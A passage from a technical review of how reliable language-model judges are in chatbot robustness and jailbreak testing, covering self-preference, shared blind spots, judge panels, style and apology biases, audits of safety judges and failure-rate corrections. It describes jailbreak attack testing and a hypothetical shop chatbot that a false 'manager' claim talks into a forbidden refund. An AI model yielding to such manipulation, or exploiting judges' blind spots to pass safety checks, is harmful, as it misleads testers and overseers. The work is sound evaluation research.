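| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, even though its ratio there was 20. A judge that misses 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have the same ratio. A likely reason for the high ratio is that a model that misreads a problem when writing the code misreads it again when judging. Favouritism would also raise the ratio, so the ratio alone can't be used to tell the two causes apart, but the judge misses a failure either way. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on so few errors that it is statistically compatible with 1.

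On the tasks where Pombal and colleagues compared methods, pass-or-fail grading produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison. This adds to the case for single-output grading, but some self-preference remains even when the requirements are completely objective.

Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced unjustified self-preference, especially with models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from more reasoning on IFEval. Yang and colleagues had more success by asking the judge which answer is better on each of five criteria and taking the majority. This lowered the bias scores of four strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average, but it only works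 for pairwise comparison.

### Related models and preference leakage

A judge can also favour models related to it. Pombal and colleagues calculated the same ratio for models from the judge's family, such as the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, and obtained similar results. Yang and colleagues note that their scores do not fully separate a judge's preference for itself from its preference for related models.

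Some relationships between a judge and the model it grades are harder to spot. Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger model, and the trained model picks up some of the stronger model's style. If the stronger model or a relative of it later acts as the judge, it may reward that style. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem preference leakage in a 2025 paper of the same name. According to Tech Times, they considered three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training data: the two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

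Suppose the shop's chatbot is a Llama model that a contractor trained on 10,000 customer-service replies written by GPT-5. A tester who picks GPT-5 as the judge may think it is independent because a different company developed Llama. The contractor could tell the tester where the replies came from, but most AI companies do not disclose the sources of their training data. A tester who buys access to a finished model therefore usually can't rule out preference leakage.

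### What cancels in a robustness test

A robustness test compares two replies from the same chatbot, so a judge's constant preference for that chatbot affects both. Suppose the reply to the clean question deserves 8.0 points out of 10 and the reply to the misspelled one deserves 7.2. A judge that adds half a point to replies from related models will give 8.5 and 7.7. The difference is still 0.8 points, so the tester measures the effect of the typos correctly. In a direct comparison, the preference likewise favors neither reply, because the same chatbot wrote both.

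The preference does not cancel when the tester applies a cut-off or grades replies as pass or fail. With a cut-off of 7.5 points, the reply to the misspelled question should fail, but the biased judge passes it. For pass-or-fail grading, suppose 8% of the replies to misspelled questions are unacceptable and the judge raises no false alarms. An unrelated judge that misses 20% of failures would report a failure rate of 6.4%. A judge with a ratio of 2 would miss 40% and report 4.8%, so the chatbot would pass a 5% threshold that it should fail.

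Comparing with clean questions doesn't fully correct the error in this example either. If 2% of the replies to clean questions are unacceptable, the true increase from the typos is 6 percentage points. The measured increase is 4.8 points with the unrelated judge and 3.6 with the related one. The bias reduces the measured increase because it hides a share of the failures, and there are more failures after the perturbation.

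Even when the judge gives scores, its self-preference may not be constant. If familiarity causes the preference, its size depends on how the reply is written. If typos in the prompt make the chatbot's reply unusually terse or informal, the judge could find the reply less predictable. It would then give a lower score even though the content is unchanged, and the tester would record a false alarm. The effect of self-preference is clearest when the shop compares two chatbots, because it raises only one chatbot's pass rate.

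### Shared blind spots

An error that the judge and the chatbot share is more serious than a constant preference, because the judge then misses the failures that the chatbot tends to produce. Suppose a customer bought the jacket on 10 July. The chatbot replies to the clean question that the customer can return it within 30 days, and to the misspelled question, "You can return it until 10 August." July has 31 days, so the deadline is 9 August, and a customer who trusts the second reply could come a day late. If the judge also treats 30 days as a month, it passes both replies. Neither swapping the order nor repeating the run would reveal the failure.

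Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper covering more than 350 models, Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models each picked one of three wrong options at random, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

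*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Replacing an old judge with a better one will usually reduce errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that an equally modern chatbot also makes.

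### How much a panel adds

A panel consists of several judges whose verdicts the tester combines, for example by averaging scores or taking a majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families matched human labels better than a single large judge, showed less self-preference, and cost less than a seventh as much.

Pombal and colleagues confirmed part of this with newer models. On IFEval, they took a majority vote among the largest judges from each of five model families. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, but some remained. The quality of the judges contributed more to the improvement than the variety of families, so adding a weak model just because it comes from a different company may help little.

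The benefit of a panel depends on how independent its errors are. Suppose k judges each score a reply, their errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With n fully independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

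Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are together about as precise as 1.5 independent judges (5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4 ≈ 1.5).

| Judges in the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The last row follows from the formula because n approaches 1/ρ as k grows. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Adding one judge with different weaknesses can therefore help more than adding several similar ones.

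A panel can't average out an error that all its judges share, just as repeated runs can't average out one judge's consistent error. If every judge gives half a point too much to replies with bullet points, the panel does too, whatever ρ is. Soumik cites work by Ma and colleagues in which combining more perspectives amplified certain biases instead of reducing them.

Majority votes have a similar limit. Suppose each of five judges misses 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, the majority vote misses only 5.8% of failures. If half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, and the rest are independent, the majority vote misses 11%. Adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 10%.

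A tester can reduce the overlap by leaving the chatbot's own model family out of the panel, along with the family that generated its training data, if known. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on outputs that are unusually predictable to it, though they did not test this. Pombal and colleagues found that requirements on which the judges often disagreed were more prone to self-preference, so a tester could have a person judge those cases.

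Agreement is harder to interpret, because judges agree both when they are all right and when they share an error, so a panel that grades for safety can be unanimous and wrong. To estimate ρ, the tester needs independent human labels to identify each judge's errors. The labelled sample should include replies that every judge passed, since a sample drawn only from disagreements would contain none of the failures that the whole panel missed.

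## Judge accuracy on outputs from adversarial tests

Some robustness tests use attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model do something it should refuse to do. Researchers call an attack on a model's safety rules a jailbreak, and they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that led to a harmful output. A judge typically labels each output as harmful or harmless. A false alarm is a harmless output labeled harmful, and a missed failure is a harmful output labeled harmless.

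Developers usually validate a language model judge on a fixed set of outputs with human labels. The judge may be less accurate on a new test because the new outputs can differ from those in the validation set, a problem known as distribution shift.

### How an attack test changes what the judge reads

Suppose a shop's chatbot correctly refuses to refund a jacket bought 45 days ago. The customer then claims to be the shop's manager, and the chatbot replies, "I'm sorry, but we don't give refunds after 30 days. As you're the manager, I've approved a full refund." The reply begins like a refusal but breaks the policy. A tester who has validated the judge only on plain refusals and plain approvals doesn't know how it handles a reply that mixes the two.

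In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) describe three sources of shift. An attack can distort the output, for example by making it less fluent. Tested models may also differ in how they write, including how they refuse. Finally, the subject matter affects how hard an output is to judge, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

A judge's overall accuracy is an average over the types of output in the sample:

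accuracy = Σ wₜaₜ

A judge's overall accuracy is Σₜ wₜaₜ, where wₜ is the share of outputs that belong to type t and aₜ is the judge's accuracy on that type. For example, a judge might be right about 98% of plain replies and 60% of replies that mix refusal with compliance. If 5% of the validation set is mixed, the judge's accuracy on that set is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 96%. If an attack makes half of the replies mixed, accuracy drops to 79%, even though the judge is the same. An attack can also produce a type of output that the validation set doesn't contain, and then aₜ is unknown for that type.

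The problem also occurs outside safety testing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to maths and general knowledge questions. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Unfamiliar text was probably part of the cause, because retraining the judges on the newer answers improved their accuracy, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The judges also did worse on questions not in their training data.

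### Style and apologies

Researchers can measure the effect of style separately by changing how an output is written while keeping its content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues did this in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) with 100 outputs from a jailbreak benchmark, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each output as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten outputs matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so an ideal judge would have changed almost none of its verdicts.

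The table shows how the story style affected four judges that their developers had trained for safety.

| Judge | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful outputs when the outputs read like stories, while Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Each percentage is imprecise because it is based on only 50 harmful outputs (WildGuard missed just five more), but the increase of 24 percentage points in HarmBench's miss rate is too large to dismiss. Bullet points slightly raised the accuracy of all four judges.

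Apologies can have an even larger effect. Models often apologize when they refuse a request, so a judge may associate apologies with safety. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose judges on outputs about misinformation, self-harm and three other safety topics. They added an apology to the start of each output and asked the judges whether the version with or without it was safer. The correct verdict was a tie because the two versions were otherwise identical.

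The apologetic version's share of verdicts exceeded the original's by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 83 with GPT-4o and 67 with Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus chose the two versions almost equally often, with the original ahead by 2 points, while Command R favored the original by 49 points.

In a more realistic test, the judges compared outputs from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all outputs from one of them. That model's win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. A model that apologizes and then complies could therefore appear safer than one that complies without apologizing. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases was still affected, but less so.

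The larger models in this study agreed with people more often than the smaller ones, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to such wording. Agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. If most of the safe outputs in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by looking for apologies, but it will fail on outputs like the reply to the supposed manager. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

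These changes in wording can happen without intent to influence the judge, but Eiras and colleagues also showed that an adversary can deliberately mislead judges.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

Schwinn and colleagues tested judges on the outputs of actual attacks. They randomly selected 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, and sent them to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They sent the requests both unmodified and altered by each of four attacks. Two attacks search for text to add to the request, one has another model reword it, and one, Best-of-N, makes random changes to it and collects many replies.

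Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most fail, so the researchers saved labelling effort by first running another judge, StrongREJECT, and having people label only the outputs it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people to label the other 4,272. Labellers scored each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

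They then used the labels to check four specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge. For the main comparison, they selected 2,746 outputs so that each combination of tested model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. A judge that guesses would be right half the time.

Many of the judges did little better than that. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the subject matter, and no attack was hardest to judge for every tested model.

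A poor cut-off can make a good judge look bad, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows the judge's sensitivity and its false alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = P(a harmful output scores higher than a harmless one) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

The AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a judge gives three harmful outputs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless outputs 0.7 and 0.3. The harmful output scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so changing the cut-off for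 calling an output harmful could not have made it reliable.

Combining the judges did not solve the problem either. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement among the judges with a concordance score:

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that flag the output. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges' verdicts were consistently wrong. The judges' errors also overlapped. On outputs where the other three judges were all wrong, three of the four judges had accuracies of only 17%, 23% and 30%.

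The researchers propose using requests whose outputs are easier to judge. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on the 41 requests they judged most accurately, compared with 57% or 53% on the full set (the paper gives both figures). This improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same judges' accuracy to choose the requests and to report the result. Even if all requests were equally difficult, the 41 with the best results would score above average by luck. Testing only these requests would also leave out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognizing.

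### What the audit leaves open

The main limitation is that people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Every harmless output in the sample was therefore one that StrongREJECT had misjudged. The sample excludes the plain refusals that judges usually classify correctly, as well as the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so the results don't show how accurate the four judges would be on all outputs from an attack test.

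None of the judges was a general-purpose frontier model, so the audit doesn't show how well one would do with a good rubric. The tested models also had no added defences, and such defences can change outputs in further ways.

Schwinn and colleagues appear to have swapped the percentages of harmful and harmless outputs. They describe 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. They also write that the number of outputs decreased from score 1 to score 5. If so, scores 1 and 2 must account for at least 40% of the sample, which suggests that the counts are right and the percentages are wrong. StrongREJECT would then have been wrong about 78% of the outputs it flagged, instead of 22%. The error doesn't affect the balanced subset, but it changes the estimate of how many reported attack successes are real.

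### Higher accuracy on the HarmBench validation set

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a much more favourable result for one of the same judges. It used 596 outputs from the HarmBench validation set, which covers many attacks and tested models, and took the majority of three human labels as the reference. It compared the HarmBench judge with three small general-purpose models, each given a short prompt to judge whether the response complied with the harmful request.

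Gao reports precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. These figures imply that about 270 of the 596 outputs were harmful, which makes it possible to calculate the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | 45% |
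| HarmBench | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

The HarmBench judge caught nearly all the harmful outputs but also flagged some harmless ones. The prompted models were usually right when they flagged an output, but they missed between a third and almost all of the harmful ones. A researcher using Qwen 2.5 3B as the judge would conclude that the attacks had almost never worked.

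This comparison favours the HarmBench judge, because its developers created the dataset to validate it. Gao didn't tune the prompt for the general-purpose models, so part of their low sensitivity may come from the prompt's wording.

### How selection and shift could explain the gap

The same HarmBench judge was right about 90% of the time in one study and about half the time in the other. Several more studies have tested it on other samples:

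- Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, labelled all 1,040 outputs that one attack produced on two Llama models, including those that no judge had flagged.
- Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used 400 outputs from five attacks, with refusals included.
- *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled outputs from ten experiments, four of which had largely questionable automated labels.

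| Study | Outputs with human labels | Accuracy of the HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | All outputs of one attack | 97% |
| Gao | Validation set for this judge | 90% |
| Mu | Five attacks, refusals included | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | Half harmful, half harmless | 83% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Ten experiments, some with questionable labels | 82% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Only outputs flagged by another judge, balanced, unmodified requests | 45% and 58% |

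Accuracy tends to be lower on samples with more difficult cases. The HarmBench judge's 97% accuracy is slightly better than the 95% it would have scored by labeling every output harmless, since only 48 of the 1,040 outputs were harmful. It missed 21 of those 48. Wan and colleagues also compared it with seven other automated evaluators, and all eight agreed on 928 outputs. On the other 112, the published counts imply that the HarmBench judge was right only about 80% of the time.

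The way outputs are selected for labeling can by itself produce a drop in accuracy as large as the one between Gao's result and the audit's. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and two judges each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The first judge flags 90 harmful and 90 harmless outputs, and people label only these 180. If the second judge catches 85 of the 90 harmful outputs but repeats 72 of the 90 false alarms, it is right about 103 of the 180, or 57%, even though its accuracy on all 1,000 outputs is 90%. If the two judges' errors were independent, the second judge's accuracy on the 180 would also be 90%. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many errors the judges share.

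The results for unmodified requests support this explanation. The HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to these requests, even though no attack had distorted them. The tested model or the subject matter may have contributed to the errors.

Leaving out refusals affects judge accuracy less than selecting outputs that another judge has flagged. Mu also tested six evaluation methods on 330 outputs without refusals, 73 of which were harmful. Precision was lower than on the first set, and only 64.7% for one method. But that method still classified 85.5% of the outputs correctly, and the best method 95.2%. Labeling every output harmless would have scored 78%. Each of the two datasets comes from researchers who also developed one of the six methods, which may have favored those methods.

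Selection probably explains much of the gap, but distribution shift also contributes. When Eiras and colleagues changed only the style of a fixed set of outputs, the verdicts changed substantially, which selection can't explain. Subject matter had a clear effect in Wan and colleagues' study. The HarmBench judge missed 16 of the 26 harmful outputs from Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

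### Different definitions of harm

Some disagreements between judges and people are about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could plausibly cause harm. For example, a model that answers a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story has complied, but nobody is likely to believe the story.

Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to assess compliance, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful. Wan and colleagues counted any attempt to comply with requests about weapons or hacking as harmful, but counted fake news only if it was capable of causing harm. A judge can therefore agree with one set of labels and disagree with the other without misreading any output. Only one person labelled the outputs in Wan and colleagues' study, and another person might have labelled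 some of them differently.

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between two models. According to the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama 3 looks more robust than Llama 2 under the HarmBench judge (1.9% against 4.4%) but less robust under OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%). The moderation tool received only the response, and many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

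### Small and large prompted judges

Gao recommends specialised judges over prompted ones, but bases this advice on prompted models with at most 7 billion parameters. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o with a prompt that stated criteria for harm agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges, including small and large models, sort the same 900 outputs from an attack test into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 1.0% of them compliant, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 22.0% compliant and GPT-OSS-20B 24.8%. Human labels on a small sample suggested a rate of about 27%. On a second set of 900 outputs, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none compliant, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them because most were refusals.

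The small judges mostly classified compliant answers as evasive, especially when the answers were written as fiction. In the first set, the reference judge labeled 26 answers to fictionally framed requests as compliant. GPT-OSS-20B labeled all 26 as compliant, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labeled none of them that way. The rubric may have contributed because it listed fiction as a typical sign of an evasive answer. Gao's yes-or-no prompt had no category for evasive answers, so the models in that study may have missed harmful outputs for a different reason.

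GPT-OSS-20B found slightly more compliant answers in both sets than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, so size alone doesn't determine how well a judge does. Bin Safi suggests counting how often a judge uses each category, which needs no human labels and would have revealed the problem with Llama 3.1 8B immediately.

### Which outputs to label

To measure a judge's accuracy in an attack test, a tester needs human labels for outputs from that test. Labelling only the flagged outputs shows how many were flagged wrongly, but not how many harmful outputs the judge missed, so the sample should also include outputs that the judge passed. The tester should report results separately for each attack, tested model and subject.

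Running several different judges can reduce the number of outputs that people need to read. In Wan and colleagues' study, people could have read the 112 outputs on which the judges disagreed and the ten that all eight flagged. These 122 outputs are 12% of the total and include at least 45 of the 48 harmful ones, because one judge, Llama Guard 3, missed only three. As with any panel, the tester would still have to label a random sample of the 918 outputs that all the judges passed.

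## How judge errors distort a measured failure rate

A robustness test usually produces a failure rate, the share of outputs that the judge marked as failures. This rate can differ widely from the share of outputs that were unacceptable, and running more tests doesn't remove the difference. A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the rate, but the correction needs human labels and adds its own uncertainty.

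### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let p be the true failure rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge catches a share Se of the real failures, so its correct alarms make up p·Se of all outputs. It also fails a share 1 − Sp of the acceptable outputs, which adds (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The reported failure rate q is the sum:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives unacceptable replies to 2% of misspelled questions, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Of 10,000 replies, 200 are unacceptable, and the judge flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable replies. The tester therefore reports 670 failures, or 6.7%, although 73% of the flagged replies are acceptable. If the threshold is 5%, the chatbot's failure rate appears to exceed it even though the true rate is well below it.

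| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 4% |

With this judge, a chatbot that never fails would still have a reported failure rate of about 5%. The false alarms and missed failures cancel out when the true failure rate is p = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], which is one third here. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above, as in a test of a very successful attack.

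The judge in this example agrees with people on about 95% of replies, but high agreement doesn't rule out such errors. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 95% agreement can overstate a low failure rate by as much as 5 points, if all its errors are false alarms.

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

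p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, the true rate. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. The result can be negative if the judge fails fewer outputs than expected from its estimated specificity.

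### A loss of robustness that never happened

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on perturbed and clean inputs, its false alarms largely cancel when the two failure rates are compared. The reported difference is then J times the true difference, where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With J = 0.85, a true increase of 10 points appears as 8.5 points.

But a perturbation can change the length, format or tone of the outputs, and with them the judge's error rates. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 2% and sensitivity stays at 0.90, but specificity is 0.97 on the original outputs and 0.93 on the perturbed ones:

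- Original: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%
- Perturbed: 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.07 = 8.7%

The reported failure rate nearly doubles although the chatbot is just as reliable as before. Correcting both rates with an average specificity of 0.95 gives −0.3% and 4.3%, which increases the false difference from 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points. If the tester uses the right specificity for each condition, both corrected rates are 2%.

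In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem when comparing the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large is the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, which is explained below.

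| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Maths (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, correcting both models' results with the same judge error rates gave the wrong model a large, statistically clear lead. The judge was very poor there, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so a better judge would distort the comparison less. But in maths, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still put the wrong model clearly ahead.

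Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with a confidence interval. In a robustness test, the tester would do the same separately for the original and the perturbed outputs, but a small sample can easily miss a difference that matters. The 95% interval around the 4-point drop in specificity above is about ±6 points with 100 labelled acceptable outputs in each condition, and about ±2.7 points with 500.

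Judge errors also distort comparisons of attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally vulnerable systems have measured average attack success rates of 46% and 60% because of differences in the judge's error rates. It also notes that attacks that add nonsense strings to a prompt may make the tested model produce confused replies, which some judges mistake for successes.

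### When one alarm is enough

Many attack tests make several attempts per request and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs. Suppose the tested model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly flags each refusal with probability f. A single refusal escapes a false alarm with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent, all N refusals escape with probability (1 − f)^N, so

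P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a judge mislabels 1% of refusals as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, 100 attempts per request would make a perfectly robust model appear broken on 63% of requests. With 10,000 attempts, which Best-of-N allows, a false alarm rate of 0.01% gives the same result.

The share of requests counted as broken depends heavily on whether the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead wrongly flags every refusal to 1% of the requests and none to the others, f is still 1% on average, but only 1% of requests count as broken. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, because replies to the same request often share the feature that misleads the judge.

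Real successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, again assuming independence. A 60% success rate could therefore come from a weakness in the model, errors by the judge, or both, and it means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

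*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If half of all flagged outputs are really harmful and the errors are independent, a set of five will include at least one harmful output 97% of the time. If a person reads all five, the judge's false alarms no longer affect the result.

For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 flagged outputs. False alarms often affected results based on repeated sampling less than results based on a single output, because most runs contained several harmful outputs. The risk of counting a false alarm as a successful attack is therefore greatest for robust models, where a reported success may rest on one flagged output among many refusals.

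### Multiplying by precision

Some researchers correct an attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are really harmful. This is simpler than the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it estimates something else. Precision equals p·Se / q, so

q × precision = p·Se

The result is the share of outputs that are real failures the judge caught. In the refund example, it is 6.7% × 27% = 1.8%, slightly below the true 2% because the judge missed a tenth of the failures.

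Gao recommends multiplying a judge's reported failure rate by its precision, but notes that this doesn't fix low sensitivity. In Gao's data, people called 45% of outputs harmful. The correction lowers the HarmBench judge's reported rate from 53% to 44%, which is nearly right. But Qwen 2.5 3B caught only 6% of the harmful outputs, and the correction lowers its reported rate from 3.0% to 2.7%, even further from 45%. Dividing by sensitivity as well would bring both estimates to 45%.

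Precision also changes with the failure rate. The judge in the refund example has a precision of 95% when half of the replies are unacceptable, but only 27% when 2% are unacceptable. A tester who measured precision on a balanced sample and applied it to the refund test would estimate a failure rate of 6.3%, about three times the true rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided that mistake by using labels from the attacks themselves. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the rates were multiplied by precision.

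### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

The Rogan–Gladen correction is exact only if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice, the tester estimates them from human labels. If people label 500 acceptable outputs and the judge passes 475, the estimated specificity is 0.95, with a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.0097

or about 1 percentage point. The correction multiplies this by (1 − p) / J, which is 0.98 / 0.85, so it contributes 1.1 points to the standard error of the corrected rate. For a true failure rate of 2%, that alone means a 95% interval from 0% to about 4%, however many outputs the judge grades.

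Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a method for calculating the full interval. They count correct outputs instead of failures, so their "sensitivity" is called specificity here, and vice versa. For a failure rate, the method works as follows:

1. The judge grades n outputs from the test, and the tester calculates the share q that it failed.
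2. People label a separate sample that contains m_A acceptable and m_F unacceptable outputs. The judge grades the same sample, which gives estimates of Sp and Se.
3. The tester adds one imaginary right verdict and one wrong verdict to each group in the labelled sample, and about two passes and two fails to the test results. Without this step, a judge that made no mistakes in a small sample would appear to have no uncertainty.
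4. The tester calculates the corrected rate p from the adjusted numbers.
5. The standard error of the corrected rate is

SE(p) = √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m_A + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m_F] / (Se + Sp − 1)

6. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate, after a small adjustment to its centre. The tester cuts it off at 0% and 100%.

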